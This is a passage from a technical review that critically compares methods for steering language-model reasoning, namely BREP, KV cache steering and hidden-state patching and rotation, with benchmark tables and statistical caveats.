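The low-rank ReFT results count against the theory that errors build up because the edit stays on during the answer. In its standard form, low-rank ReFT edits only prompt tokens, so it stops before the answer starts. If Liang and colleagues used it that way, the edit that stopped earliest lowered scores the most on four of the five tests, and by a wide margin on the hardest ones. The MATH500 score also fell, to 43.7%, with LoRA, which adds no vector to the hidden states.

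A simpler explanation would be the training text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already solves most of these problems in its own way, and training it to imitate someone else's solutions may make it worse. That would also help explain why ordinary ReFT doubled the score of the much weaker LLaMA-2 chat model in Huang and colleagues' experiments. BREP would then be safer because it imitates only the openings of those solutions, and the original model generates the rest of the answer without edits.

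### Does editing fewer tokens help?

Liang and colleagues varied $k$ with $n$ fixed at 8, and varied $n$ with $k$ fixed at 64. The GSM8K scores below appear to be for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scores 80.0% unedited and 82.8% with BREP.

| Number of tokens | Varying the training length $k$ | Varying the edited length $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 82.3 |
| 8 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| 16 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| 32 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
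| 64 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| 128 | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| 256 | 81.4 | 80.7 |
| 512 | 81.0 | – |

Accuracy in the last column falls slightly as more tokens are edited, from an average of 82.2% for 4 to 32 tokens to 80.9% for 64 to 256. But the whole column spans 2.1 points, less than the margin of error of about 2.9 points for comparing any two of its scores. The runs also appear noisy, since accuracy in the $k$ column drops to 78.4% at 128 tokens and is back to 81.4% at 256.

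In a separate test, Liang and colleagues removed one part of BREP at a time. With the edit left on for the whole answer, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.4% on GSM8K, and from 42.7% to 37.6% on MATH500. Training on full solutions gave 81.0% and 40.2%, and removing the size control gave 80.0% and 39.4%. They ran the same test on a Qwen model, where leaving the edit on cost 1.8 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH500. (They label it Qwen3-8B, but its full-BREP scores match those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the main results.)

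These comparisons isolate the number of tokens edited at test time, as long as the learned vector is the same, but they don't show why that number matters. A vector trained on the first 64 tokens wasn't trained on the 200th, so it might do badly there even if errors did not build up. Training and editing over the same stretch, for several lengths, would remove that mismatch. Editing eight tokens in the middle of the answer would show whether the benefit comes from editing few tokens or from editing the first ones.

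Even if the result holds, limiting the edit to the first tokens has a modest effect. RED scored 73.8% on this model, 9 points below BREP. BREP scored 80.4% when the edit was applied throughout the answer, so most of the gap must come from the other changes.

The evidence on vector length is weaker still. Liang and colleagues report that accuracy peaks at a length of 0.608, but six of the eight lengths they plot lie between 0.589 and 0.609. They do not report runs at widely spaced lengths, such as 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, with everything else unchanged.

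### Evidence from other edits

Other experiments also show that a lot can depend on the first token. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features. They strengthened one feature, in one layer, while the model chose its first answer token. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3% with a direct prompt, and from 79.3% to 84.1% with a CoT prompt. The gain with the CoT prompt is about the same size as BREP's on that model. Across the six models they tested, the average gain with a CoT prompt was 1.9 points, compared with 1.8 for BREP across the five models it was tested on.

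Adding a single word to the prompt can give much of the benefit of a trained edit. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector for the last layer by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. The vector acted at every token, but its main effect was to make the answer start with "To" or "Step". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about three-quarters of the vector's gain without any edit. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding "Step" beat the vector when the model always picked the most likely token, possibly because the vector disturbed later steps. *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* also reports better accuracy in mathematics from optimizing only the opening of the answer, for example the first 32 tokens, and letting the original model write the rest.

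*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of how often to edit, using a very small model (3 million parameters) trained on puzzles in which it must combine six numbers to reach a target. The researchers added vectors associated with correct reasoning once before the first calculation, before every calculation, or at still more points. More frequent edits changed more answers, mostly for the worse. This is evidence that repeated edits can do harm, but the single early edit didn't reliably help either.

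Spacing the edits out may be enough to keep their effects from building up. *VERS* (2026) edits only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3–5% of all tokens. It ran 789 long answers through the model twice, once with the edits and once without, and found that the edited states in the cache changed later tokens very little.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the build-up theory. They added a constant vector in every layer at every token, which is almost exactly the edit that Liang and colleagues blame for disturbing numbers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on 500 GSM8K problems rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, matching full fine-tuning. The unedited model scored 87.3% in Liang and colleagues' setup, so the gain doesn't show better reasoning than a good prompt can produce. But the model still got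 most of the arithmetic right with the vectors added at every token. The vectors were also trained by reinforcement learning on solutions the model wrote itself, so it never had to imitate anyone else's.

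## One change to the cache before generation

Cache steering needs no training and edits the cache once, before the model writes the first answer token. Belitsky and colleagues introduced it in July 2025 in *KV Cache Steering for Inducing Reasoning in Small Language Models*, later retitled *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. They wanted a small model to answer as if it had just read several worked examples with reasoning, without the examples taking up space in the prompt.

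### Making the vectors

The reasoning steps come from GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. Belitsky and colleagues gave it questions and correct answers from each test's training set, and it wrote the steps in between. The steering vectors are average differences between prompts whose worked examples include those steps and prompts whose examples give only the answers.

The researchers take the small model's keys and values at the last prompt token, usually the line break before the answer. This token can attend to the whole prompt, so its keys and values can reflect whether the examples contained reasoning. The researchers average over 100 to 400 pairs of prompts to get a key vector $S_l^k$ and a value vector $S_l^v$ for each layer $l$.

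Every question in a test gets the same vectors, so the vectors can't contain the answer to any particular question. At most they carry something the GPT-4o solutions have in common, such as their style.

### Adding them once

When a test question comes in, the model processes it without any worked examples. The experimenters then change the cache at one position, in every layer:

$$K_l^* = K_l + c^k S_l^k \qquad\qquad V_l^* = V_l + c^v S_l^v$$

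Here $c^k$ and $c^v$ are the strengths of the two edits. On most of the tests, the edit worked best at the same kind of token that the vectors came from, which is the last one in the prompt. This creates a timing problem. Once that token's keys and values are in the cache, the model has already used the same column to predict the first answer token, so the edit would come too late to affect it. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as another line break, to the end of the prompt. The model processes the extra token after the edit, attends to the edited entry, and predicts the first answer token from there. (The extra token is a small change to the prompt in its own right, so a fair comparison needs it in the unedited prompt too.)

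Despite the two formulas, Belitsky and colleagues left the keys unchanged in most of their main experiments, setting $c^k$ to zero for 23 of the 24 combinations of model and test. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, gives a likely reason. Many current models mark a token's position by rotating its key but not its value. Suppose a key is $(1, 0)$ at one position and the model rotates it by 90 degrees at another, to $(0, 1)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $(1, -1)$, although the content is identical. The prompts with reasoning are longer than the ones without, so their last tokens are at different positions, and subtracting their keys mixes this difference in position with any difference in content. When Pustovit added key differences at full strength, coherent output fell to 27%, whereas adding value differences did not cause such a drop.

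Some kinds of edits do work on keys. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that multiplying cached keys by a constant improved instruction following more than multiplying cached values did. Multiplying a key by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so it doesn't interfere with the rotations that encode position.

### Why the effect does not build up in the same way

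In one attention head, a later token receives the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by an attention weight $a_j$. If the experimenters edit only the value at position $p$, and the weights stay the same, the sum becomes

$$\sum_j a_j V_j + a_p\, c^v S^v$$

At a strength of 6, a token that attends to position $p$ with a weight of 0.05 receives an extra $0.3\,S^v$, while a token with zero weight on $p$ receives nothing extra.

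Ordinary activation steering adds a vector to the hidden state of every new token. The layers above transform the changed state, and the model caches keys and values computed from it. The next token attends to those and also gets the vector, so after 200 tokens the cache holds 200 steered entries. *Improving Activation Steering* calls this contamination of the KV cache and says it makes conversations less coherent with each turn. Cache steering edits the cache at only one position. The hidden states at that position don't change, so the edit at layer 5 doesn't affect the edit at layer 6 there.

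Belitsky and colleagues don't add the vector again after the initial edit, which removes one cause of runaway effects. But they go a little too far in concluding that they can edit every layer without the effects adding up. Each new token reads an edited value in every layer, so its own state can drift further from normal as it passes through the layers. The model then stores keys and values from that state too.

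A second possible advantage is that the edit doesn't directly change the queries of new tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Don't Lose Focus* that steering queries can draw attention away from important parts of the prompt and harm reasoning. Their method, which limits that shift, reduced the harm by a factor of five to seven.

### Results on four tests

Besides GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and PIQA, Belitsky and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The table shows percent accuracy with greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most likely next token. The unedited model got no instruction to reason. The CoT prompt added "Let's think step by step". For activation steering, the researchers added a vector at every new token, after trying several middle layers and three strengths.

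| Test | Model | Unedited | CoT prompt | Activation steering | Cache steering | Cache steering and CoT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | SmolLM2, 360M | 8.5 | 10.4 | 7.7 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| | Qwen2, 0.5B | 17.4 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 18.0 | 25.5 |
| | Llama 3.2, 1B | 45.6 | 46.1 | 45.4 | 46.3 | 47.2 |
| | Llama 3.2, 3B | 68.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 72.1 |
| | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 77.9 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 75.7 |
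| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 76.3 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 77.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | SmolLM2, 360M | 24.3 | 26.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 25.3 |
| | Qwen2, 0.5B | 39.5 | 37.2 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 38.8 |
| | Llama 3.2, 1B | 53.7 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 55.0 | 56.1 |
| | Llama 3.2, 3B | 74.3 | 77.1 | 74.2 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 84.6 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 83.1 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
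| CommonsenseQA | SmolLM2, 360M | 19.7 | 22.1 | 19.7 | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| | Qwen2, 0.5B | 47.4 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 45.4 |
| | Llama 3.2, 1B | 53.6 | 54.7 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| | Llama 3.2, 3B | 70.3 | 72.6 | 69.1 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 69.8 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 73.9 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 75.3 | 74.4 |
| PIQA | SmolLM2, 360M | 50.4 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 52.5 |
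| | Qwen2, 0.5B | 52.1 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| | Llama 3.2, 1B | 65.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| | Llama 3.2, 3B | 69.4 | 76.9 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 78.3 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 80.3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 80.0 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 |

Cache steering beat the unedited model in 20 of the 24 pairs, but usually not by much. The average gain was 2.6 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.6 on PIQA, 1.0 on CommonsenseQA and 0.1 on GSM8K. It also beat activation steering in 19 pairs, although only three of those were on GSM8K.

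Four of the gains are larger than the margin of error for two independent runs, which is roughly 2.5 to 3.5 points for these four. Two are on ARC-Challenge (Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini) and two are on PIQA (Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B). Chance alone would probably produce about one such gain.

Belitsky and colleagues also tested sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. They generated five answers to each question, and all four large gains appeared again, at 3.1 to 4.3 points, so these improvements are probably real. The rest of the sampling results are weaker than the greedy ones, with the edit ahead in only 14 of the 24 pairs. Qwen2 lost 3.3 points on CommonsenseQA and Llama 3.2 1B lost 2.5 on PIQA, although Belitsky and colleagues describe the edit as either improving accuracy or leaving it level.

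### Why GSM8K barely moves

On GSM8K with greedy decoding, two of the six models did worse with the edit than without it, and four did better with the CoT prompt than with the edit. With sampling, five of the six did worse with the edit. All of the changes are small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that the edit had little effect.

Belitsky and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen problems like those in GSM8K during training and write out their steps without being asked. If so, an edit that makes them write steps has little to add. The answer lengths fit this explanation. Without the edit, the models wrote between 142 and 214 tokens on a GSM8K problem, while four of the six wrote fewer than 80 on a CommonsenseQA question.

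Results from a vector that He and colleagues built as a comparison for their own method support this explanation. The vector is also an average difference between CoT and direct prompts, but they added it to the hidden states throughout the answer. With a direct prompt, which discourages written steps, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 24.5% to 68.4%. In the cache steering experiment, the same model scored 76.3% without steering and 75.8% with it. The difference in starting prompts probably accounts for much of this contrast, and testing cache steering with a direct prompt would be an obvious next step.

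The smaller Qwen2 model doesn't fit so well. It could do better on GSM8K, since the CoT prompt, a five-word instruction, raised its score by 7.5 points and activation steering raised it by 6.4. Cache steering did not bring out that ability. It raised the score by 0.6 points and lengthened the average answer by one token.

The edits on GSM8K were also much weaker. The value strength $c^v$ was 1 for four of the models, 2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3 for Qwen2, compared with 4 to 10 on the other tests. Presumably stronger edits did worse when Belitsky and colleagues searched for good settings. With edits this weak, the GSM8K scores are little evidence of how a strong cache edit affects arithmetic.

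### Longer answers

On the other three tests, the edit changed the length of the answers much more than their accuracy. This table gives averages over the six models.

| Test | Tokens, unedited | Tokens, CoT prompt | Tokens, cache steering | Gain from CoT prompt | Gain from cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 174 | 191 | 181 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 121 | 190 | 304 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
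| CommonsenseQA | 65 | 146 | 299 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| PIQA | 119 | 201 | 364 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

With the edit, Phi-4-mini's answers on CommonsenseQA grew from 62 tokens to 443, but its accuracy rose only 0.2 points. Llama 3.2 1B wrote three times as much on PIQA and lost 1.5 points. The clearest example of length without accuracy is SmolLM2, whose answers to the multiple-choice questions grew from 19 to 39 tokens to about 300 or more. Its scores with the edit, 27.1%, 22.0% and 51.3%, are barely above chance. The edit taught it nothing about the questions, so it could only produce text that looked like an explanation.

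The extra text also makes answers slower. Belitsky and colleagues found that cache steering adds almost no time per token, while activation steering adds a good deal. But a model that writes two and a half times as many tokens on ARC-Challenge needs roughly two and a half times as long to answer.

The edit still helps on some multiple-choice questions, possibly because it changes how the response opens. The unedited Llama 3.2 1B tends to start with "The correct answer is B" and then justify that choice. With the edit, it starts with something like "To understand why" and names an option at the end. In a question about how a college should plan for more parking, the unedited model chooses B immediately and wrongly lists "limiting access to parking lots" as part of the planning process. With the edit, it goes through the stages in order (gather data, hear from the community, build, gather more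 data) before choosing C, the correct answer, and the written steps seem to have helped.

In other examples, the steps are useless or harmful. One question is why most of a group of Maryland plants died in desert conditions. The edited model writes that option B doesn't explain the deaths, then chooses B anyway, which is correct. Another question is how the invention of the windshield wiper helped people. The unedited model answers that it made driving safer in bad weather. The edited model first discusses visibility in the rain, then the time drivers lost by stopping and starting their cars, and finally chooses the option that wipers kept people from driving too fast.

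That last choice also shows how much the results depend on the scoring, because the reasoning about stopping and starting matches none of the options. After every answer, the scoring program adds "So the correct choice is" and lets the model continue for a few tokens. If this produces no valid option, the program forces the model to pick one. Every answer therefore gets a letter, even if the text before it made no sense. Belitsky and colleagues acknowledge that errors in extracting the answer are still common, and that some models reason their way to the right answer and then give the wrong letter.

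Studies of unedited models also give no reason to expect longer answers to be better. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did best on MATH-500 when its answers were fairly short, getting 91.1% of problems right, compared with 24.4% among the longest tenth of its answers. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed almost no such drop. The 1-billion-parameter model in *ThinknCheck* (2026), which checks claims against documents, did best with explanations of medium length. Hard questions tend to get long answers, so these patterns don't prove that length lowers accuracy. *DenseSteer* steered small models towards fewer, more informative steps, which is nearly the opposite of what cache steering does, and improved their accuracy on several mathematics tests.

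### Copying a style of reasoning

To find out what the vectors carry, Belitsky and colleagues wrote solutions to 20 ARC-Challenge questions in several styles and made a vector for each style. They added these vectors to SmolLM2's cache for 20 other questions and measured how often the answers had the intended structure. The rate was 95% for numbered steps, 95% for chains of "if" and "therefore", and 90% for analogies, but only 35% for a strategy followed by its execution and 15% for premises and inferences in square brackets.

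So one edit to the cache can transfer a fairly specific way of writing, though much of the effect seems to be on the opening words. Every answer in the strategy style began with "Strategy:", but many then repeated the word in a loop, which Belitsky and colleagues attribute to too strong an edit. The bracketed answers often started with a bracket but continued as normal prose.

The vectors transferred the style but not the knowledge needed to answer correctly. In one question, a meteorite makes a planet spin faster, and the correct answer is that its days get shorter. With the analogy vector, the model began "Just like Earth, planets with higher rotation rates tend to have more massive cores", and with the bracket vector, it wrote that the planet's density would decrease.

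Pustovit got a similar result by editing cached values to make models write more careful code. On a scale from 0 to 9, Qwen3-8B's score for careful coding rose from 0.60 to 1.93, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 1.47 to 2.47. Putting the same examples in the prompt as text raised the scores more, to 3.67 and 3.80 respectively. The middle third of the layers accounted for all of the edit's effect in Qwen and nearly all of it in Llama, which suggests that cache steering may not need to edit every layer.

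### Settings, size and a small replication

Belitsky and colleagues say the method is robust to its settings, which they tested with Llama 3.2 1B on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy stayed between 53.1% and 55.7% with 100 to 1,000 pairs of prompts, and between 52.4% and 55.8% with different numbers of worked examples in each prompt. It peaked at 55.0% with a value strength of 6 and fell below 52% at strengths above 8. A small edit to the keys gave the best score, 56.4%, although the main experiments with this model did not edit the keys.

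But the unedited model scores 53.7%, which is inside most of these ranges. A robust method would produce scores that hardly change with the settings, but so would a method that has little effect on accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B gained 5 points on the same test, so it would have been a better model to try this on.

The main results use settings chosen separately for each model and test by a small search over the strengths, the number of pairs and the number of examples, whereas the CoT prompt had nothing to tune. The search would also inflate the scores if it used any of the test questions. On a test of this size, picking the best of five settings that have no effect could add about a point, and the average gain over all 24 combinations of model and test is only 1.3 points.

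Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *The Density of Thought*, tried a similar edit on a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They made the vector from 20 CoT prompts and 20 direct prompts, changed only the values, and tested the model on 60 GSM8K problems. It solved 31 without the edit and 32 with it. They also had the model write itself a hint about how the quantities in each problem were related. It solved 28 with the hint alone and 39 with both the hint and the edit. Kalhan and colleagues think the hint gives the model something to reason about and the edit helps it reason, but the gain from 31 to 39 is 13 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 17 points for 60 problems.

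There is very little evidence on larger models. Belitsky and colleagues tested one and thought larger models might gain more, but the average gain didn't rise steadily with size among their six small models. It was 1.6 points for SmolLM2, the smallest, and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest.

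## Replacing or rotating a single hidden state

Cache steering uses the same vectors for every question in a test. Mehrafarin and colleagues instead took one hidden state from a model's chain of thought about a question and copied it into a direct prompt for the same question, so the edit could carry information specific to that question. They tested this on the full GSM8K test split with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

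They saved the state of every token in the chain, at every second layer and the last layer, and copied each state separately to the last position of the direct prompt. The direct prompt is an instruction to give only the final number, without steps, but after a patch the model can write up to 400 tokens. A patch counts as successful if the last number in the output is the correct answer.

Llama got 8.7% of the questions right with the direct prompt and 84.6% with the CoT prompt. Qwen got 19.8% and 89.2%. At least one patch gave the correct answer on 99.5% of the questions for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. For Llama, this includes 205 of the 211 questions on which the chain of thought had ended in a wrong answer.

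### A very low starting point

The direct score is so low partly because this prompt stops the model from writing steps, with answers averaging about one token. The same Llama model scored 24.5% with the direct prompt that He and colleagues used, where answers averaged 17 tokens. It scored 76.3% in the cache steering experiment, which had no instruction to write steps or to answer directly.

Language models often reason even when the prompt asks for only the final answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, gave 29 open models such prompts for GSM8K problems. On average, 43% of a model's answers ran past 16 tokens, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. Of the long answers the researchers sampled, 63% contained a reasoning step.

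An edit that only gets Llama to write freely again could therefore gain nearly 70 points over Mehrafarin and colleagues' direct prompt without making the model better than it ordinarily is.

### Thousands of tries per question

Llama's chains average about 170 tokens, and the researchers patched from 17 layers, so they tested roughly 2,900 patches per question. They scored every patch against the answer key. The 99.5% is the share of questions for which at least one patch produced the right answer.

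With that many tries, even a very unreliable edit would look good. If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right number, at least one of 2,900 would succeed 99.7% of the time. Real patches on the same question resemble each other, so they would succeed less often than this, but the results still show how much searching over many patches helps. Some patches made Llama write little more than stray symbols or repeated tokens. Only 3.0% of these outputs ended in the correct answer, yet at least one did so for 29.2% of the questions. Patches that led to a bare answer of a few words were right 10.8% of the time and produced at least one correct answer for 92.7% of the questions.

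One of the successful examples that Mehrafarin and colleagues show may be luck of this kind. In the problem, James buys birthday candles for two sons, one aged 12 and the other four years younger, and a pack of five candles costs 3 dollars. He needs 20 candles, or four packs, which cost 12 dollars. After the patch, the model writes only "12", which is the correct answer but also the older boy's age.

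Generating many answers and keeping the best one improves accuracy even without editing hidden states. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had Qwen2.5-7B write 12 solutions to each of several harder mathematics problems. A single solution was right 70% of the time. Using the answer key to pick the best of the 12 raised accuracy to 91%, but taking the most common answer raised it only to 75%. The model often wrote a correct solution but had no good way to identify it. Mehrafarin and colleagues' search has the same problem, with over 200 times as many candidates.

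The random-vector control doesn't settle how much of the 99.5% is due to searching. For 100 questions, Mehrafarin and colleagues took the roughly 65,000 patches that had worked and mixed each copied state $h$ with a random direction $\hat u$ at right angles to it, while keeping its length the same:

$$\tilde h = \lVert h\rVert\left(\alpha\,\hat h + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\hat u\right)$$

The patched vector is the original state at $\alpha = 1$ and a random vector of the same length at $\alpha = 0$. The success rate fell from 100% at $\alpha = 1$ to 67.0% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 20.7% at $\alpha = 0$. So the direction of the state matters, although about a fifth of the successful patches also worked with a random vector.

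But they left out the patches that had failed, because noise might turn some of those into successes by chance. To interpret the 99.5%, a reader needs to know how often that happens. A better control would run the full search with 2,900 random vectors per question and count the questions that at least one of them solves.

The average success rate avoids this problem because it doesn't use the answer key to pick a state. About 26% of Llama's patches worked across all tokens and layers, so patching in a state picked at random from the chain gives roughly three times the accuracy of the direct prompt, but less than a third of the accuracy of the CoT prompt.

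### One early location

The more convincing result comes from fixing the location in advance. Mehrafarin and colleagues looked for the single token position and layer that worked on the most questions, taking the state there from each question's own chain. The best location was in the first quarter of the chain, where Llama answered 71% or 80% of the questions correctly, depending on how much it could write afterwards. The best location in any later quarter reached at most 24%.

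They used the test answers to choose the location, but this matters little here. They made one choice for all 1,319 questions, and the standard error at 71% is only 1.2 points, so even picking the best of several hundred locations should add no more than a few points.

A state that early is unlikely to contain the solution, because the model has written little or none of the arithmetic yet. It more likely encodes that an explanation will follow, and perhaps how to begin it. This fits the model's need for room to write after the edit. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter of the chain worked best, presumably because some already contained the final number. However, the useful location varied so much between questions that finding one for most questions required searching at least 50 locations.

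A patch at the best early location gives 71–80% accuracy, close to but below the CoT prompt's 84.6%. We would expect this if the copied state has the same effect as the CoT instruction. A good test would be to copy the state from a different question's chain. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the state would not need to contain anything about the particular question.

### Which states work, and what the model writes next

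Mehrafarin and colleagues sorted the tokens by their role in the chain. The table shows how often a patch from each kind of token produced the correct answer.

| Token in the chain | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Person or thing in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Other words | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Operator, such as + | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| Result of a calculation | 19.2% | 11.9% |
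| Number going into a calculation | 13.2% | 11.5% |

The outputs help explain why "eats" is more useful than the result of a subtraction. Patches from number tokens made Llama give a bare answer about 70–80% of the time, and bare answers were usually wrong. Patches from verbs led to a full solution in 30% of cases, and more than 60% of those solutions were right. Over all tokens, full solutions were right 62.5% of the time and bare equations 51.8%.

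Much of a patch's effect could depend on the first word it produces. Mehrafarin and colleagues print ten patches that worked where the chain had failed. In the five at layer 13 or above, the output starts with the token the patched-in state came from. The patch labeled "need" produces "need to find out how many days", "splitting" produces "splitting the check means", and "increases" produces "increases the value of the house". None of the five patches at layer 11 or below does this.

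The "increases" patch is at layer 32, Llama's last layer, so it can directly affect only the first word of the answer. The unedited model writes the rest. Typing "increases" at the start of the answer should have the same effect.

The same is true of every patch at the last layer, which was Qwen's most successful layer, at 35.3%. In Llama, the late layers averaged 30.0%, close to the 31.4% average for the middle layers. These patches can succeed even if the copied state contains no solution. It may be enough for the patch to produce a word that commits the model to writing a sentence when the prompt asked for a number.

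In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) improved the scores of base models, which have had no training in following instructions, by fixing only the first two tokens of the answer, without editing hidden states. Starting with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%. They chose each opening without using the correct answers, by picking the one after which repeated attempts agreed most.

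They also changed "okay" to "chicken" throughout part of Olmo's training text and retrained the model on it. With "Chicken" as the opening word, the retrained model scored 60.6% on GSM8K, compared with 2.2% for a model retrained on the original text. The word has nothing to do with arithmetic, but it had come before a lot of reasoning in training.

The answer's first word probably doesn't fully explain the patches' effect. Full solutions were correct less often when the copied state came from a number token than when it came from a verb. The copied state may have carried a misleading number, or an answer that opens with a number may be harder to continue well. Forcing the first word without copying a state, for the same questions and tokens, would separate these two explanations.

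A successful patch from a failed chain also doesn't prove that the chain contained the solution. In one example, Imma feeds each of her three cats 60 grams of food twice a day, and the model has to work out how many days 720 grams will last. The original chain leaves out the number of cats and answers 6. With the "need" patch, the model includes it and correctly answers 2. The solution might have been in that state, or the patch might just have started another attempt that happened to go better. Failed chains had fewer successful patches than correct ones (a median of 8.1% per question), which Mehrafarin and colleagues take as a sign that useful information was sparser in failed chains. It could also mean that those questions were harder for any attempt.

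A small experiment by Yuan and colleagues fits the second reading. They took problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, and copied states from a correct chain into a new one. Accuracy fell from 65% to 35% for Qwen2.5-3B and stayed at 33% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The copied states should have helped if they carried the solution, but not if they mostly start the model writing steps, since it was already doing that.

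### Rotating towards a direction built for each question

In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas used the outcomes of such patches to build a new edit. They tested it on 9,120 questions from GSM8K, StrategyQA and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic, language and arithmetic problems.

For each question, the model first writes a chain of thought. The researchers save the hidden state of every token at a late layer (29 of 32 for Llama, 25 of 28 for Qwen), then patch each state into the direct prompt. A state is "recovering" if it leads to the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

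They then average the question's recovering states to get $c^+$ and its failed states to get $c^-$. The direction for the question is

$$d = \lVert c^+\rVert\,\frac{c^+ - 0.5\,c^-}{\lVert c^+ - 0.5\,c^-\rVert}$$

The subtraction matters because the two averages are only about 27 degrees apart in Llama. For example, let $c^+ = (3, 4)$ and $c^- = (4, 3)$, which point at angles of 53 and 37 degrees. Then $c^+ - 0.5\,c^- = (1, 2.5)$ points at 68 degrees, which is past the recovering average and farther from the failed one.

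Finally, the researchers rotate the state $z$ at the last position of the direct prompt towards $d$, once, before the model writes anything:

$$z \leftarrow \lVert z\rVert\,\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)\,\hat z + \sin(t\theta)\,\hat d}{\sin\theta}$$

Here $\hat z$ and $\hat d$ are $z$ and $d$ scaled to length one, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $t$ is how far to turn. The main experiments use $t = 1$, which simplifies the formula to $\lVert z\rVert\,\hat d$, so the state keeps its length and takes the direction of $d$. In the example, a state of length 10 becomes about $(3.7, 9.3)$ whatever its original direction.

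The next table gives the average accuracy over the 25 tasks and the average number of tokens written after the prompt.

| Condition | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| CoT prompt | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct, rotated to the recovering average | 80% | 17 | 82% | 18 |
| Direct, rotated to the question's direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
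| Direct, rotated to the failed average | 9% | 4 | 16% | 6 |
| Direct, rotated to the task's average direction | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

Rotating the state only three-quarters of the way also gave Llama 85%, and replacing it with a target between half and four times the usual length gave 83–85%, so these settings mattered little. But repeating the full rotation at every generated token, with the recovering average as the target, cut accuracy to 6% for both models. This is unsurprising, because every token's state then points the same way at that layer, whatever the model has just written.

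### The correct answer is part of the edit

Because the edit depends on the correct answer to the question it is tested on, its gain from 46% to 85% with 19 tokens is less impressive than it looks, even though the CoT prompt needs ten times as many tokens to reach 69%.

Suppose the answer to a StrategyQA question is yes. The recovering states make the model say yes, and most of the failed states make it say no or nothing usable. Averaging the first group and subtracting half of the second therefore gives a direction that favors saying yes. If the answer had been no, the labels would have been swapped for the same chain and patches, and the direction would favor saying no. The model could follow either direction without any knowledge of the subject.

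This problem affects most of the tasks. Six have two possible answers and 16 are multiple choice, which leaves only three where the model has to produce a number. The results for some of Llama's tasks are below.

| Task | Direct | CoT | Question's direction | Task's average direction | Tokens with question's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9% | 85% | 86% | 32% | 39 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0% | 66% | 82% | 48% | 55 |
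| Counting objects | 41% | 80% | 89% | 40% | 11 |
| StrategyQA | 64% | 75% | 87% | 45% | 9 |
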